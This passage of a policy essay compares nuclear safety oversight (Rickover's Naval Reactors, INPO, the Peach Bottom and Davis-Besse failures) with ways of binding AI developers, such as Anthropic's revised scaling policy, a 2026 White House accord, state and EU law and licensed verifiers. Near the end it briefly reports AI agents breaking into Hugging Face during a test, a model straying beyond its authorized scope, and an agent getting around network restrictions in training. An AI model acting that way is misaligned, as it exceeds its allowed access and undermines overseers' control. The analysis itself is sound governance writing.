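Rickover warned the subcommittee against copying only part of his program. He told them about an admiral who had asked for one of Rickover's procedures to make his conventional ships more reliable, but it hadn't worked. "You cannot separate out and use the pieces which you like," he said. That may be true, but it was also convenient for him as the program's founder, because he could tell anyone who copied it and failed that they had left something out.

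Rickover thought civilian reactors could be operated safely. When a senator asked him about this in his last testimony, in 1982, he answered "Absolutely, sir," according to Atomic Insights' *Admiral Rickover’s Final Testimony to Congress*. His office was responsible for the reactor at Shippingport, a Pennsylvania power station that a private utility operated.

### The institute the utilities founded

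President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, issued in October 1979, called for strict government standards but warned that meeting them would not guarantee safety. The commissioners therefore also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence."

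The utilities had already begun to organize. As the commission's findings reached the newspapers, the head of a Michigan utility described the industry's plans to a meeting of engineers (Selby, in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*). In December the utilities opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

INPO's first president was Eugene Wilkinson, who had been the first captain of Nautilus. Zack Pate, who succeeded him in 1984, had commanded a nuclear submarine and worked on Rickover's staff. A later chief executive, James Ellis, was a retired admiral with nuclear training. These men brought the Navy's habit of grading a plant by watching its people work, but they could hardly give INPO Rickover's authority, because the companies it inspected also paid for it and sat on its board.

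INPO now evaluates each plant about every two years, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends two weeks at the plant, watching the work and comparing it with a written list of objectives. The plant's managers have to reply to the team's findings in writing.

INPO normally keeps its reports confidential. But some became public because Austin (1988), the chief operating officer of Philadelphia Electric, had to send them to the NRC. They show how the process worked in the 1980s:

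- Before the final meeting, Pate sent the company's chief executive extracts from the evaluators' notes, with the recurring problems marked in the margin.
- The team then presented its findings to the chief executive and Austin in person.
- INPO graded the whole plant from 1, the best, to 5, which it called "marginal". Pate asked to discuss the grade with the two men privately.
- A plant with a poor grade got extra visits and an earlier evaluation.

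INPO also showed the grades to the chief executives of all the utilities at a yearly meeting. An executive might ignore a critical report from his own engineers, but a poor grade was probably harder to ignore when his peers could see it. INPO kept the grades secret from the public, which made it easier for plant staff to speak frankly but also meant that people living near a plant with a 5 didn't know its grade.

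INPO accredited the plants' training programs too. Each utility had to assess its own training, host a visiting team and then defend the program before an accrediting board. In 1985 the NRC decided to rely on this system instead of writing its own training rules. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that a voluntary system did not satisfy the law, and in 1993 the NRC made such training mandatory.

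Insurance gave the utilities another reason to cooperate. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they owned jointly, covered the cost of long shutdowns and property damage. As a condition of coverage, the insurer asked Philadelphia Electric to have INPO send it every evaluation report, and the company agreed in November 1984. The letters that Austin forwarded show that the insurer could see a bad grade, but they don't confirm the common claim that a better grade also lowers a plant's premium.

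### Why competitors' mistakes mattered

The best-known explanation of why the utilities accepted this is in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The book draws on more than 100 interviews and describes safety practices before 1979 as appalling. Its title refers to how each company's future depended on the way the others ran their plants, because an accident at one plant would turn the public and the government against all of them.

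After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC had the other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer shut down for changes. The plant's undamaged reactor did not run again until 1985. A well-run utility could therefore lose a great deal of money because of a careless one several states away, and before INPO it had no good way to find out which ones were careless.

This shared danger gives every company a reason to want the others to be safe, but less reason to spend money on its own plant, since most of the harm from an accident there would fall on other people. INPO used the companies' interest in one another's safety to put pressure on the worst performers. Rees called the result "communitarian regulation", meaning that the companies enforced shared values on one another as a close community does. He admired INPO and studied it during its first fifteen years, so his book doesn't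 cover how it performed later.

### Peach Bottom

The hardest test came at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant with two working reactors. INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline there in December 1984 and told the company's leaders. A year later, INPO gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". He followed up with more letters and a private meeting. The NRC was worried too, and its chairman met Everett privately in November 1986.

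That same month INPO raised the plant's grade to 4, although the evaluators still blamed many incidents on poor supervision. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Witnesses later described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO had identified weak supervision more than two years before the shutdown, but its evaluators hadn't discovered what operators did on quiet nights, which scheduled visits are badly suited to revealing. Rickover had his representatives watch crews for at least two hours at a time, particularly at night, so that the crews would get used to them and behave normally. The NRC also missed the problem, although one of its inspectors had seen a Peach Bottom operator dozing in 1985, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom Chronology*.

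Six engineers from General Electric exposed the problem. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 to make the shifts more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers told the utility's managers what they saw, and when nothing changed, they told the NRC.

The company kept resisting INPO after the shutdown. In October 1987, INPO's team presented another list of problems, and Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganized. In December, Pate asked for the records of the company's internal investigation, and Austin at first refused. Pate insisted that INPO had "an inherent right to know", but he had no legal power to demand the records. Austin eventually let one INPO manager read them at the company's headquarters.

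On January 11, 1988, Pate wrote to the company's board that the operators and plant managers had taken the blame while apparently nobody at headquarters had. He asked the company to give copies to the insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. In his cover letter to the NRC, Austin wrote that Pate had raised no new substantive issues, but that senior management accepted full responsibility. Everett and Austin both left within months. The company put a veteran of the nuclear navy in charge of the site, and the reactors restarted in 1989.

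Pate also objected to the company's recovery plan, which added inspectors on every shift, a management assistance staff, a larger quality department and several review groups. He thought that so many overseers would undermine the managers who were supposed to be responsible, a concern Rickover would have recognized. He pointed out that the operators had resented the General Electric engineers, who were also outsiders, and that this resentment had probably made the operators' behavior worse. But those engineers were also the ones who reported the behavior. When line managers are part of the problem, line responsibility works badly, and someone from outside has to be able to reach the regulator.

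So INPO's private pressure failed for more than two years at a plant it had correctly identified as one of the worst, and worked only after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO's opinion then mattered a great deal, because the board needed to know whether new procedures would be enough or it also needed new executives.

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse had a second close call 25 years after its valve stuck. In March 2002, workers repairing cracks in the lid of its reactor vessel found a cavity about the size of a football. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through roughly six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the pressurized water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly. NRC analysts later estimated the chance of core damage during the year before the discovery at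 about 6 in 1,000.

There had been plenty of signs. Rust-colored particles kept clogging the filters of the plant's radiation monitors, and dried boric acid covered parts of the lid. The staff had left some of the deposits in place after earlier shutdowns. INPO's teams visited regularly during these years, and the NRC had inspectors based at the plant, but neither got the problem fixed.

In 2001 the NRC wanted plants of this type to inspect their reactor lids for cracks by the end of the year. It drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, then let the owner, FirstEnergy, run the plant until the following February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had given too much weight to the cost of an earlier shutdown. Even a regulator with the power to close a plant can hesitate to use it, and INPO did not have that power.

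The plant stayed closed for two years, and the episode cost its owner about $600 million. INPO responded by telling utilities to examine their own attitudes to safety, and its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) was part of this effort. INPO had by then been evaluating plants for more than twenty years, and it still had to remind companies not to put production first.

### What improved, and why

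American plants did get much better. The figures below are approximate averages, except for the shutdowns, which are for a typical reactor.

| Measure | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 56% | 88% |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation | More than 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| Combined yearly radiation dose to workers, per reactor | 790 person-rem | 120 person-rem |

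The first row makes the improvement look faster than it was. Plants produced unusually little in 1980 because the accident had led to extra shutdowns and repairs. They produced about 65 percent of the maximum in 1978 and 66 percent in 1990. Most of the increase came in the 1990s, after INPO had been working for a decade. Automatic shutdowns fell sharply in the 1980s, and that timing is more consistent with INPO having had an effect.

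There has also been no core meltdown in the United States since 1979. American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 of their roughly 5,000 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, the one meltdown would have had nearly a 10 percent chance of falling in that early period. Even that overstates the evidence that reactors became safer, because the utilities founded INPO in response to the accident, and any count that starts just after a disaster will tend to look good.

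At least three other things changed at the same time:

- The NRC required new equipment, better control rooms and more operators with engineering knowledge. It also stationed inspectors at every plant.
- The companies gained experience. Many of the plants were new in 1979, and machines often break down most in their first years.
- Better running became more profitable. From the late 1990s, many plants were sold to companies that competed to sell electricity. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that this change, together with mergers, raised the plants' output by about 10 percent.

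No comparable group of American plants stayed outside INPO, so nobody can separate its effect from other causes. It probably helped most by telling each plant what had gone wrong at the others, since that had not happened after the first Davis-Besse incident.

Critics thought the regulator had handed too much responsibility to the industry. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) took its title from an NRC manager's complaint in 1987 that his agency had given in to industry pressure and left the industry to regulate itself. POGO, a watchdog group, also quoted a warning that the NRC had put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. No such accident followed, but the estimate had given that outcome about the same odds as an accident.

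Devanney, who blogs about the cost of nuclear power, criticizes INPO from the opposite direction, arguing that it is an expensive monopoly. He says that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium, and that nobody inside INPO has a reason to weigh safety against cost. He also notes that the big utilities control it. His complaints about cost and control are in tension, since owners who wanted to save money could presumably have made INPO cheaper and more lenient. They haven't, which suggests they find its strictness useful.

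### What made the peer pressure work

The most important condition was a regulator that could close a plant, as Peach Bottom had shown. The NRC's shutdown order stopped two reactors there from earning money. It also made INPO's help more valuable to the other utilities, because a plant that fixed its problems early was less likely to receive such an order.

The companies also shared the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute. In 1979 the maximum was $5 million per reactor, and Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988. Through their joint insurer, the utilities also paid for one another's damaged plants. An accident at the plant with the lowest grade could therefore cost every owner money, as well as hurt the industry's reputation.

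Finally, the utilities of the 1980s seldom competed, because most were monopolies in their own areas. State regulators also usually let them pass reasonable costs on to customers. A company lost nothing by showing another's engineers how it ran its pumps. INPO survived when many plants later began to compete. That is encouraging, but the utilities had built it before they were rivals, and they all sold the same electricity, so a plant could not win customers by keeping its way of operating a reactor secret.

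After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, Ellis and Pate explained INPO to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the presidential commission investigating the disaster, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission urged oil companies to police themselves in a similar way, in addition to stronger government oversight. Its *Safety is not proprietary* said the industry had to transform its own safety culture.

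The commission saw that oil companies, like nuclear utilities, depended on government permission, knew more than their regulators and could suffer for the failures of the worst company among them, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. But nuclear power involved only 26 utilities at 66 sites. The oil industry was much more fragmented, and its companies had trade secrets to protect and had to worry more about breaking antitrust law by cooperating, as Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* explained.

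In 2011 the oil companies set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main trade association. The commission had advised them to keep any such body separate from the institute, because it also lobbied against regulation.

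## What could bind an AI developer from outside

Nuclear utilities took their own institute seriously partly because a federal regulator could close their plants. No American agency appears to have comparable legal power over AI developers, so most of a developer's safety rules last only as long as its leaders want to keep them.

### What the state gives Naval Reactors

The director of Naval Reactors has one customer, the Navy, and no American competitor, so he can refuse to approve a reactor without worrying that the Navy will buy one from somebody else. Only Congress can take away his authority, and Congress also pays for his office and laboratories. An AI developer's safety office, by contrast, has whatever authority the executives grant it. The developer's money comes from investors and customers who want better models, and several rivals would serve those customers if it stopped.

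In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser then about to join OpenAI, explained why delay costs AI developers so much. They spend enormous sums training a model and recover much of the money in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. A shipyard that waits four months for a valve, by contrast, still has the same customer afterward.

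A government could supply some of these advantages more easily than others. It can pass a law, and it can pay inspectors without paying for the models they inspect. But it could remove competition only by merging the companies or taking them over.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

A company can undo its own rule, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shown. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On February 24, 2026, it released a third version without that pledge. The new version allows more flexible responses than the old policy's binary trigger, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI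 safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do. A company that stopped alone would fall behind while the others carried on. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Firstpost reported. He also thought the original policy had not kept up with the technology. The company added that the federal government was now prioritizing competitiveness and growth over safety.

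If a careful company pauses and three careless ones don't, the public may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over the others. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but every developer can make it. It is also most persuasive when competition is fiercest, which is when a pause is most likely to matter.

Anthropic was entitled to make the change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticized the company for giving up hard commitments but credited it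 for doing so openly instead of quietly breaking them later.

Putting the 2023 policy into a statute would probably have been a mistake, because parts of it were soon out of date. The law behind Naval Reactors avoids this problem by protecting the director's power to set reactor standards without specifying details such as the thickness of a valve. A law for AI developers could similarly establish who may change the required test scores and leave the scores themselves out of the statute.

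### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems
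- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The signatories left open whether the steps should become law "over time". Trump also said the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). There is no formal way to enforce the accord (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

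At a later meeting, on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31 too. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

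The signatories also did not specify who is qualified to be an auditor or what counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or give an auditor such a narrow task that the largest risks fell outside it. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications, but her criticism is sound. NASA's shuttle program, for example, had safety staff before the Columbia accident, but the program decided how much of their work to buy.

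In the earlier example, a model scores slightly above its limit when a competitor is about to launch. An auditor hired under the accord could report that the company's controls had failed, and the board committee could then demand a delay. But if the board preferred to release the model, nobody outside the company could use the accord to stop it.

The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which may get them into legal trouble. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring. The utilities of the 1980s rarely competed with one another, so they could share their methods with less risk. AI developers may need Congress to permit some kinds of cooperation before they can police each other without legal risk.

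### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

These evaluators would resemble Naval Reactors' field representatives. An evaluator on site every day could notice that staff had rerun a test until the score fell, which an annual auditor might miss. But an evaluator inside an AI company has access only because the company allows it, while a shipyard can't send a field representative home for stopping an unsafe operation. The public pledges don't seem to settle who would choose the evaluators, who would pay them, or whether they could tell the government what they had found. Neither company seems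 to have promised that an evaluator could halt a training run.

A law could make this arrangement much stronger, even without giving evaluators a veto, by granting them a right of access and protecting them from removal. If the company released the borderline model anyway, its executives would know that someone independent had seen the score and could report it.

### State and European law

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. California's law, SB 53, is in force and carries penalties. Illinois went further by requiring outside audits from 2028.

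These laws make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own policy, but the company still writes that policy. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an advocacy group for AI regulation, criticizes the state laws for not guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate. An auditor could catch a company that broke its promise to pause, but would have much less to object to if the company had withdrawn the promise first.

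California added more laws in 2026. Crowell & Moring reported in October that the state had just created a process for validating AI auditors, which might answer part of Desai's complaint. Another California bill, SB 813, was meant to protect developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organization. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* described the bill as having failed, but published accounts conflict, so its status is unclear.

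Congress could also override these state laws. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed replacing them with a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) warned that if Congress canceled the state rules before the federal evaluators had working methods, developers could operate for years without either state rules or federal evaluation.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers, and developers cannot choose or dismiss its regulator, the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal.

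A developer with a borderline model therefore has something to lose in Europe. But it could release the model elsewhere first, and the Commission probably couldn't stop it from training the model in the United States or using it internally. The Commission's powers are only about four months old, so there is little evidence of how firmly it will use them.

### Licensed private verifiers

Some scholars and legislators want governments to license private organizations that would certify AI developers. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Congress was still considering the bill in October, and it does not appear to have become law since. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot program that may approve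 up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it.

Ball makes the best practical case for this approach. He argues that verifiers could pay much higher salaries than the government does, buy computing power quickly and invent new ways to audit, including continuous checks by AI. Foreign governments might also trust them more than an American agency. He admits that verifiers would at first mostly check companies against the companies' own frameworks, because nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard. He also has a stake in the idea, since he is going to work at OpenAI and is affiliated with Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it.

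AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier who failed a borderline model could lose the contract to a more lenient competitor. The government could revoke the lenient verifier's license, but only if it knew enough to recognize a bad audit. By contrast, Naval Reactors pays its own engineers to judge the contractors' work.

As an alternative, AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. The nuclear utilities' joint insurer had a similar reason to ask for inspection reports. Insurance would work best for accidents that are common enough to price and small enough for the insurer to cover. An insurer can't lose more than it has, so it would have much less reason to care how far a disaster's damage exceeded that amount.

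ARI suggests a more gradual approach. It argues that no healthy market for verifiers exists yet, so government examiners should do all the examinations at first. Later, a developer could choose one verifier for each type of risk while the government continued its own examinations. In the last phase, the government would assign a second verifier to work alongside the one the developer chose. A verifier whose report was too favorable to the developer could expect the other to contradict it. The government would always decide whether the standards were adequate. This seems better than relying on a license alone, although it needs expert public staff that supporters of private verifiers doubt the government can hire.

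### When the government stops a release

The federal government has already blocked releases, without a clear law or a public standard. In June 2026 Trump ordered a nominally voluntary program for testing new models. According to Ball, the administration then revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball called this licensing in practice and said nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was still withholding its rules for these models from the public in August.

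Officials who can block an AI model but have no standard to judge it by hold only part of the technical authority that Naval Reactors has. Naval Reactors can refuse a valve because it has written down what a valve must withstand and employs engineers who can judge the evidence. Without a standard, officials can block a safe model as easily as a dangerous one, and the developer can't learn from their refusal how to improve.

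The government also had trouble keeping experts. Ball said he knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. Officials had recently hired a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models, but dismissed him within days. If the job had come with an eight-year term and required qualifications, as the director of Naval Reactors' job does, officials would have found it harder to appoint or dismiss someone casually.

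The table compares the main arrangements as of December 2026, including the two that exist only as pledges or pilots.

| Who does the checking | Who chooses them | Who pays | Who can remove them | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of Naval Reactors | Two secretaries, with the president's approval | Congress | The two secretaries together | A reactor's design, test or operation |
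| Auditor under the accord | The company | The company | The company | Nothing directly |
| Embedded evaluators | Not publicly settled | Not publicly settled | The company, by ending access | Nothing directly, as far as announced |
| Auditor under Illinois law, from 2028 | Probably the company | Probably the company | Probably the company, but it still needs an audit | Nothing directly |
| Licensed verifier | The company, from an approved list | The company | The company, or the state by revoking the license | Its own certificate |
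| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | The EU budget | The European Parliament | Sale in the EU |
| Federal officials under the 2026 testing program | The president | Congress | The president | Public release, in practice |

Congress could give federal officials firmer authority, and the companies disagree about how much power it should grant. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says decisions about the pace of AI should not rest with any one company. But under its plan, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release and could not block the release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan contrasts this with Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause four months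 earlier, which is consistent with its plan if its real objection was to pausing on its own.

ARI would let senior officials halt development or release immediately in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials therefore couldn't block a model indefinitely without explaining themselves. The emergency power might not help with the borderline score, because the evidence that a model is dangerous may remain ambiguous until somebody misuses it.

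Even well-designed powers could end up serving the companies. Khan points out that officials who keep revising their standards are constantly open to influence from whoever knows the technology best, usually the developers. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its testing methods with the companies it would test. Naval Reactors avoided such influence by training its own experts over decades. There are only about five leading developers to examine, so Khan thinks government-run assessment could be both faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

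A law binding every American developer would address Kaplan's complaint about domestic rivals, but it would not stop foreign companies. Ball also warns that long delays could undermine investment in data centers, because investors are counting on customers around the world. Both problems are serious and get worse the longer a release is delayed, so the government has good reason to publish its requirements and decide quickly. They are weaker reasons to deny it any power to stop a release.

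### A single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a more drastic possibility, in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She asks how to make such a project safer if it happens, without arguing for or against it. The project would have everything Naval Reactors gets from the state, including freedom from domestic rivals.

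Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts and proposed several safety features. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. Before each new stage, the project's staff would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue. Either the technical staff or the leadership could trigger an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks would not be judging their own work. An engineer who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue for her, and the project would have to resolve the dispute.

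In some ways this is better than Naval Reactors' procedure, in which a single director makes the final decision. But the board would oversee a project that the government had probably created to reach AGI before China or another adversary. The Soviet Union rushed the submarine K-19 to sea because of a similar military rivalry. A president in a hurry could ask Congress to weaken the board, or could fill its vacancies with people who agreed with him.

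A single project would also concentrate power, which is an even bigger problem. A submarine reactor propels a submarine, whereas a very capable AI could help whoever controlled it to spy on opponents, influence elections or run a war. Ball thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only a few powerful groups, including the federal government, have access to the best systems. Competing companies are harder to supervise, but competition keeps any one of them from having the only such system. Hastings-Woodhouse herself warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. A single project therefore looks like a poor way to obtain legal authority over safety. Congress could grant that authority while leaving the companies separate.

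### A Rickover for the Navy's AI

Two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, made a narrower proposal in *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, which they wrote for War on the Rocks when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was new. They wanted the Chief of Naval Operations to put one technically trained officer in charge of the Navy's AI weapons, with control over the program's structure, its training and whom it admitted. The center would give this officer a second source of authority, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did for Rickover.

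Their main purpose was to get AI into the fleet faster. They admired Rickover for building a nuclear submarine in less than eight years, and wanted an officer who would push the program's interests aggressively. But an officer chosen for his determination to field a weapon may be reluctant to stop it. The proposal also did not include the fixed term or legal protection that Rickover's successors have.

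Their strongest argument is that operators need enough training to understand AI well enough to distrust it, and to judge when a standard procedure doesn't fit the situation. Shutting down a confused AI system might usually be the safest choice, but not in the middle of a fight. The rule that cut off Thresher's steam had a similar weakness.

The officer's authority would cover only the Navy's own systems, and private companies would still train most of the models inside them. A June 2026 directive requires those companies to get approval before they disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). This protects sailors from losing a system in combat, but it could also delay a developer that wanted to withdraw a model after finding a dangerous fault. Someone in the Navy would need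 the knowledge and authority to approve the withdrawal quickly.

The second source of authority would also have been weaker than Rickover's. The Atomic Energy Commission was outside the Navy's chain of command. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was part of the Defense Department, as the Navy is, so the Secretary of Defense could have overruled both the center and the Navy. In 2022 the Pentagon folded the center into a new office, so the Navy's AI officer would have held a memorandum of understanding signed by an organization that no longer existed.

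## Which internal powers and practices an AI developer could adopt

An AI developer can give its safety staff more power without waiting for Congress. Companies' safety policies already tend to include conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Someone has to decide whether those conditions have been met, and that person may have little protection against executives who want to go ahead.

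### Who can stop a model today

Anthropic has published the most detailed rules of the three companies considered here. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models. Every three to six months, the company's experts write a report on the risks of its models. The officer and the chief executive then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the analysis is adequate and what to do next, according to the version in force since July 2026 (Anthropic). The policy's rules on procedure and governance don't cover what happens if the two disagree, how long the officer serves, or the conditions for dismissing the officer.

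Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, according to AI Productivity. He was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he shared responsibility for building the models he had to approve. This arrangement is closer to Naval Reactors than to SUBSAFE, because at Naval Reactors the same engineers answer for a plant's safety and its schedule.

Anthropic's board has to approve a risk report only if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the same risk anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must then agree too. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect and can remove a majority of its directors. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so they would have to work through the board. According to *Anthropic's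 corporate structure* (loops, 2026), trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs them is not public.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company addressed the committee's concerns. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted terms that kept the committee under the nonprofit that controls the company. Those terms give the committee some outside backing, which is unusual.

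But the committee needs reliable information. The board relied on an advisory group to tell it when to overrule the chief executive. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that the chief executive appointed this group after consulting the board. Its membership rotated every year, and nothing protected its members from removal.

At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, one or more corporate councils review and approve the response plan when a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability. The comparison of the companies' plans names no individual who must agree before the model goes further.

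### Stopping without a naval-style office

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, after it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. So a company can stop a valuable product over a safety problem without a director who has a fixed term and a legal veto.

It's much harder to say whether OpenAI would do this again. The public accounts don't seem to show who made the decision or whether anyone senior opposed it. OpenAI had begun releasing an earlier Astra model only weeks before, so it still had a new product to sell. It was also under intense scrutiny because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The decision would be harder if the test result were borderline, OpenAI were under less scrutiny and a rival were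 about to launch. The public also hears more often about models that companies hold back than about models they release over an engineer's objection.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models and had moved the early training of its next model from November to January. He wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and said that no particular safety problem had caused the training delay. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued and that the company could extend the delay.

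*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, even though the company had first sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier. One day's share price is weak evidence that investors don't always punish caution, and a safety director would matter more when they do.

### Permission before training

The director of Naval Reactors has to give permission before a new reactor first runs. If an AI developer waits until release to ask for permission, its model may already have caused harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and staff can give a new model access to important systems long before any customer uses it.

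A developer could instead require separate permission before a large training run, before its own staff use the new model, and before release. OpenAI's first safety framework already had one threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by thezvi, welcomed the separate thresholds. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and European law, covers models OpenAI has released but only some of those it uses internally.

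Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the first permission has to concern the plan. The director would want to know what the model could connect to during training, who would watch it, and which results would make the team stop. The team could answer with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to training as well as release.

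OpenAI set a condition of this kind in September 2026. After an agent got around its network restrictions during training, the company paused training of its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. The condition applies at the right stage, before training resumes, but the company's own confidence is a weaker test than a written safety case that somebody outside the training team can reject.

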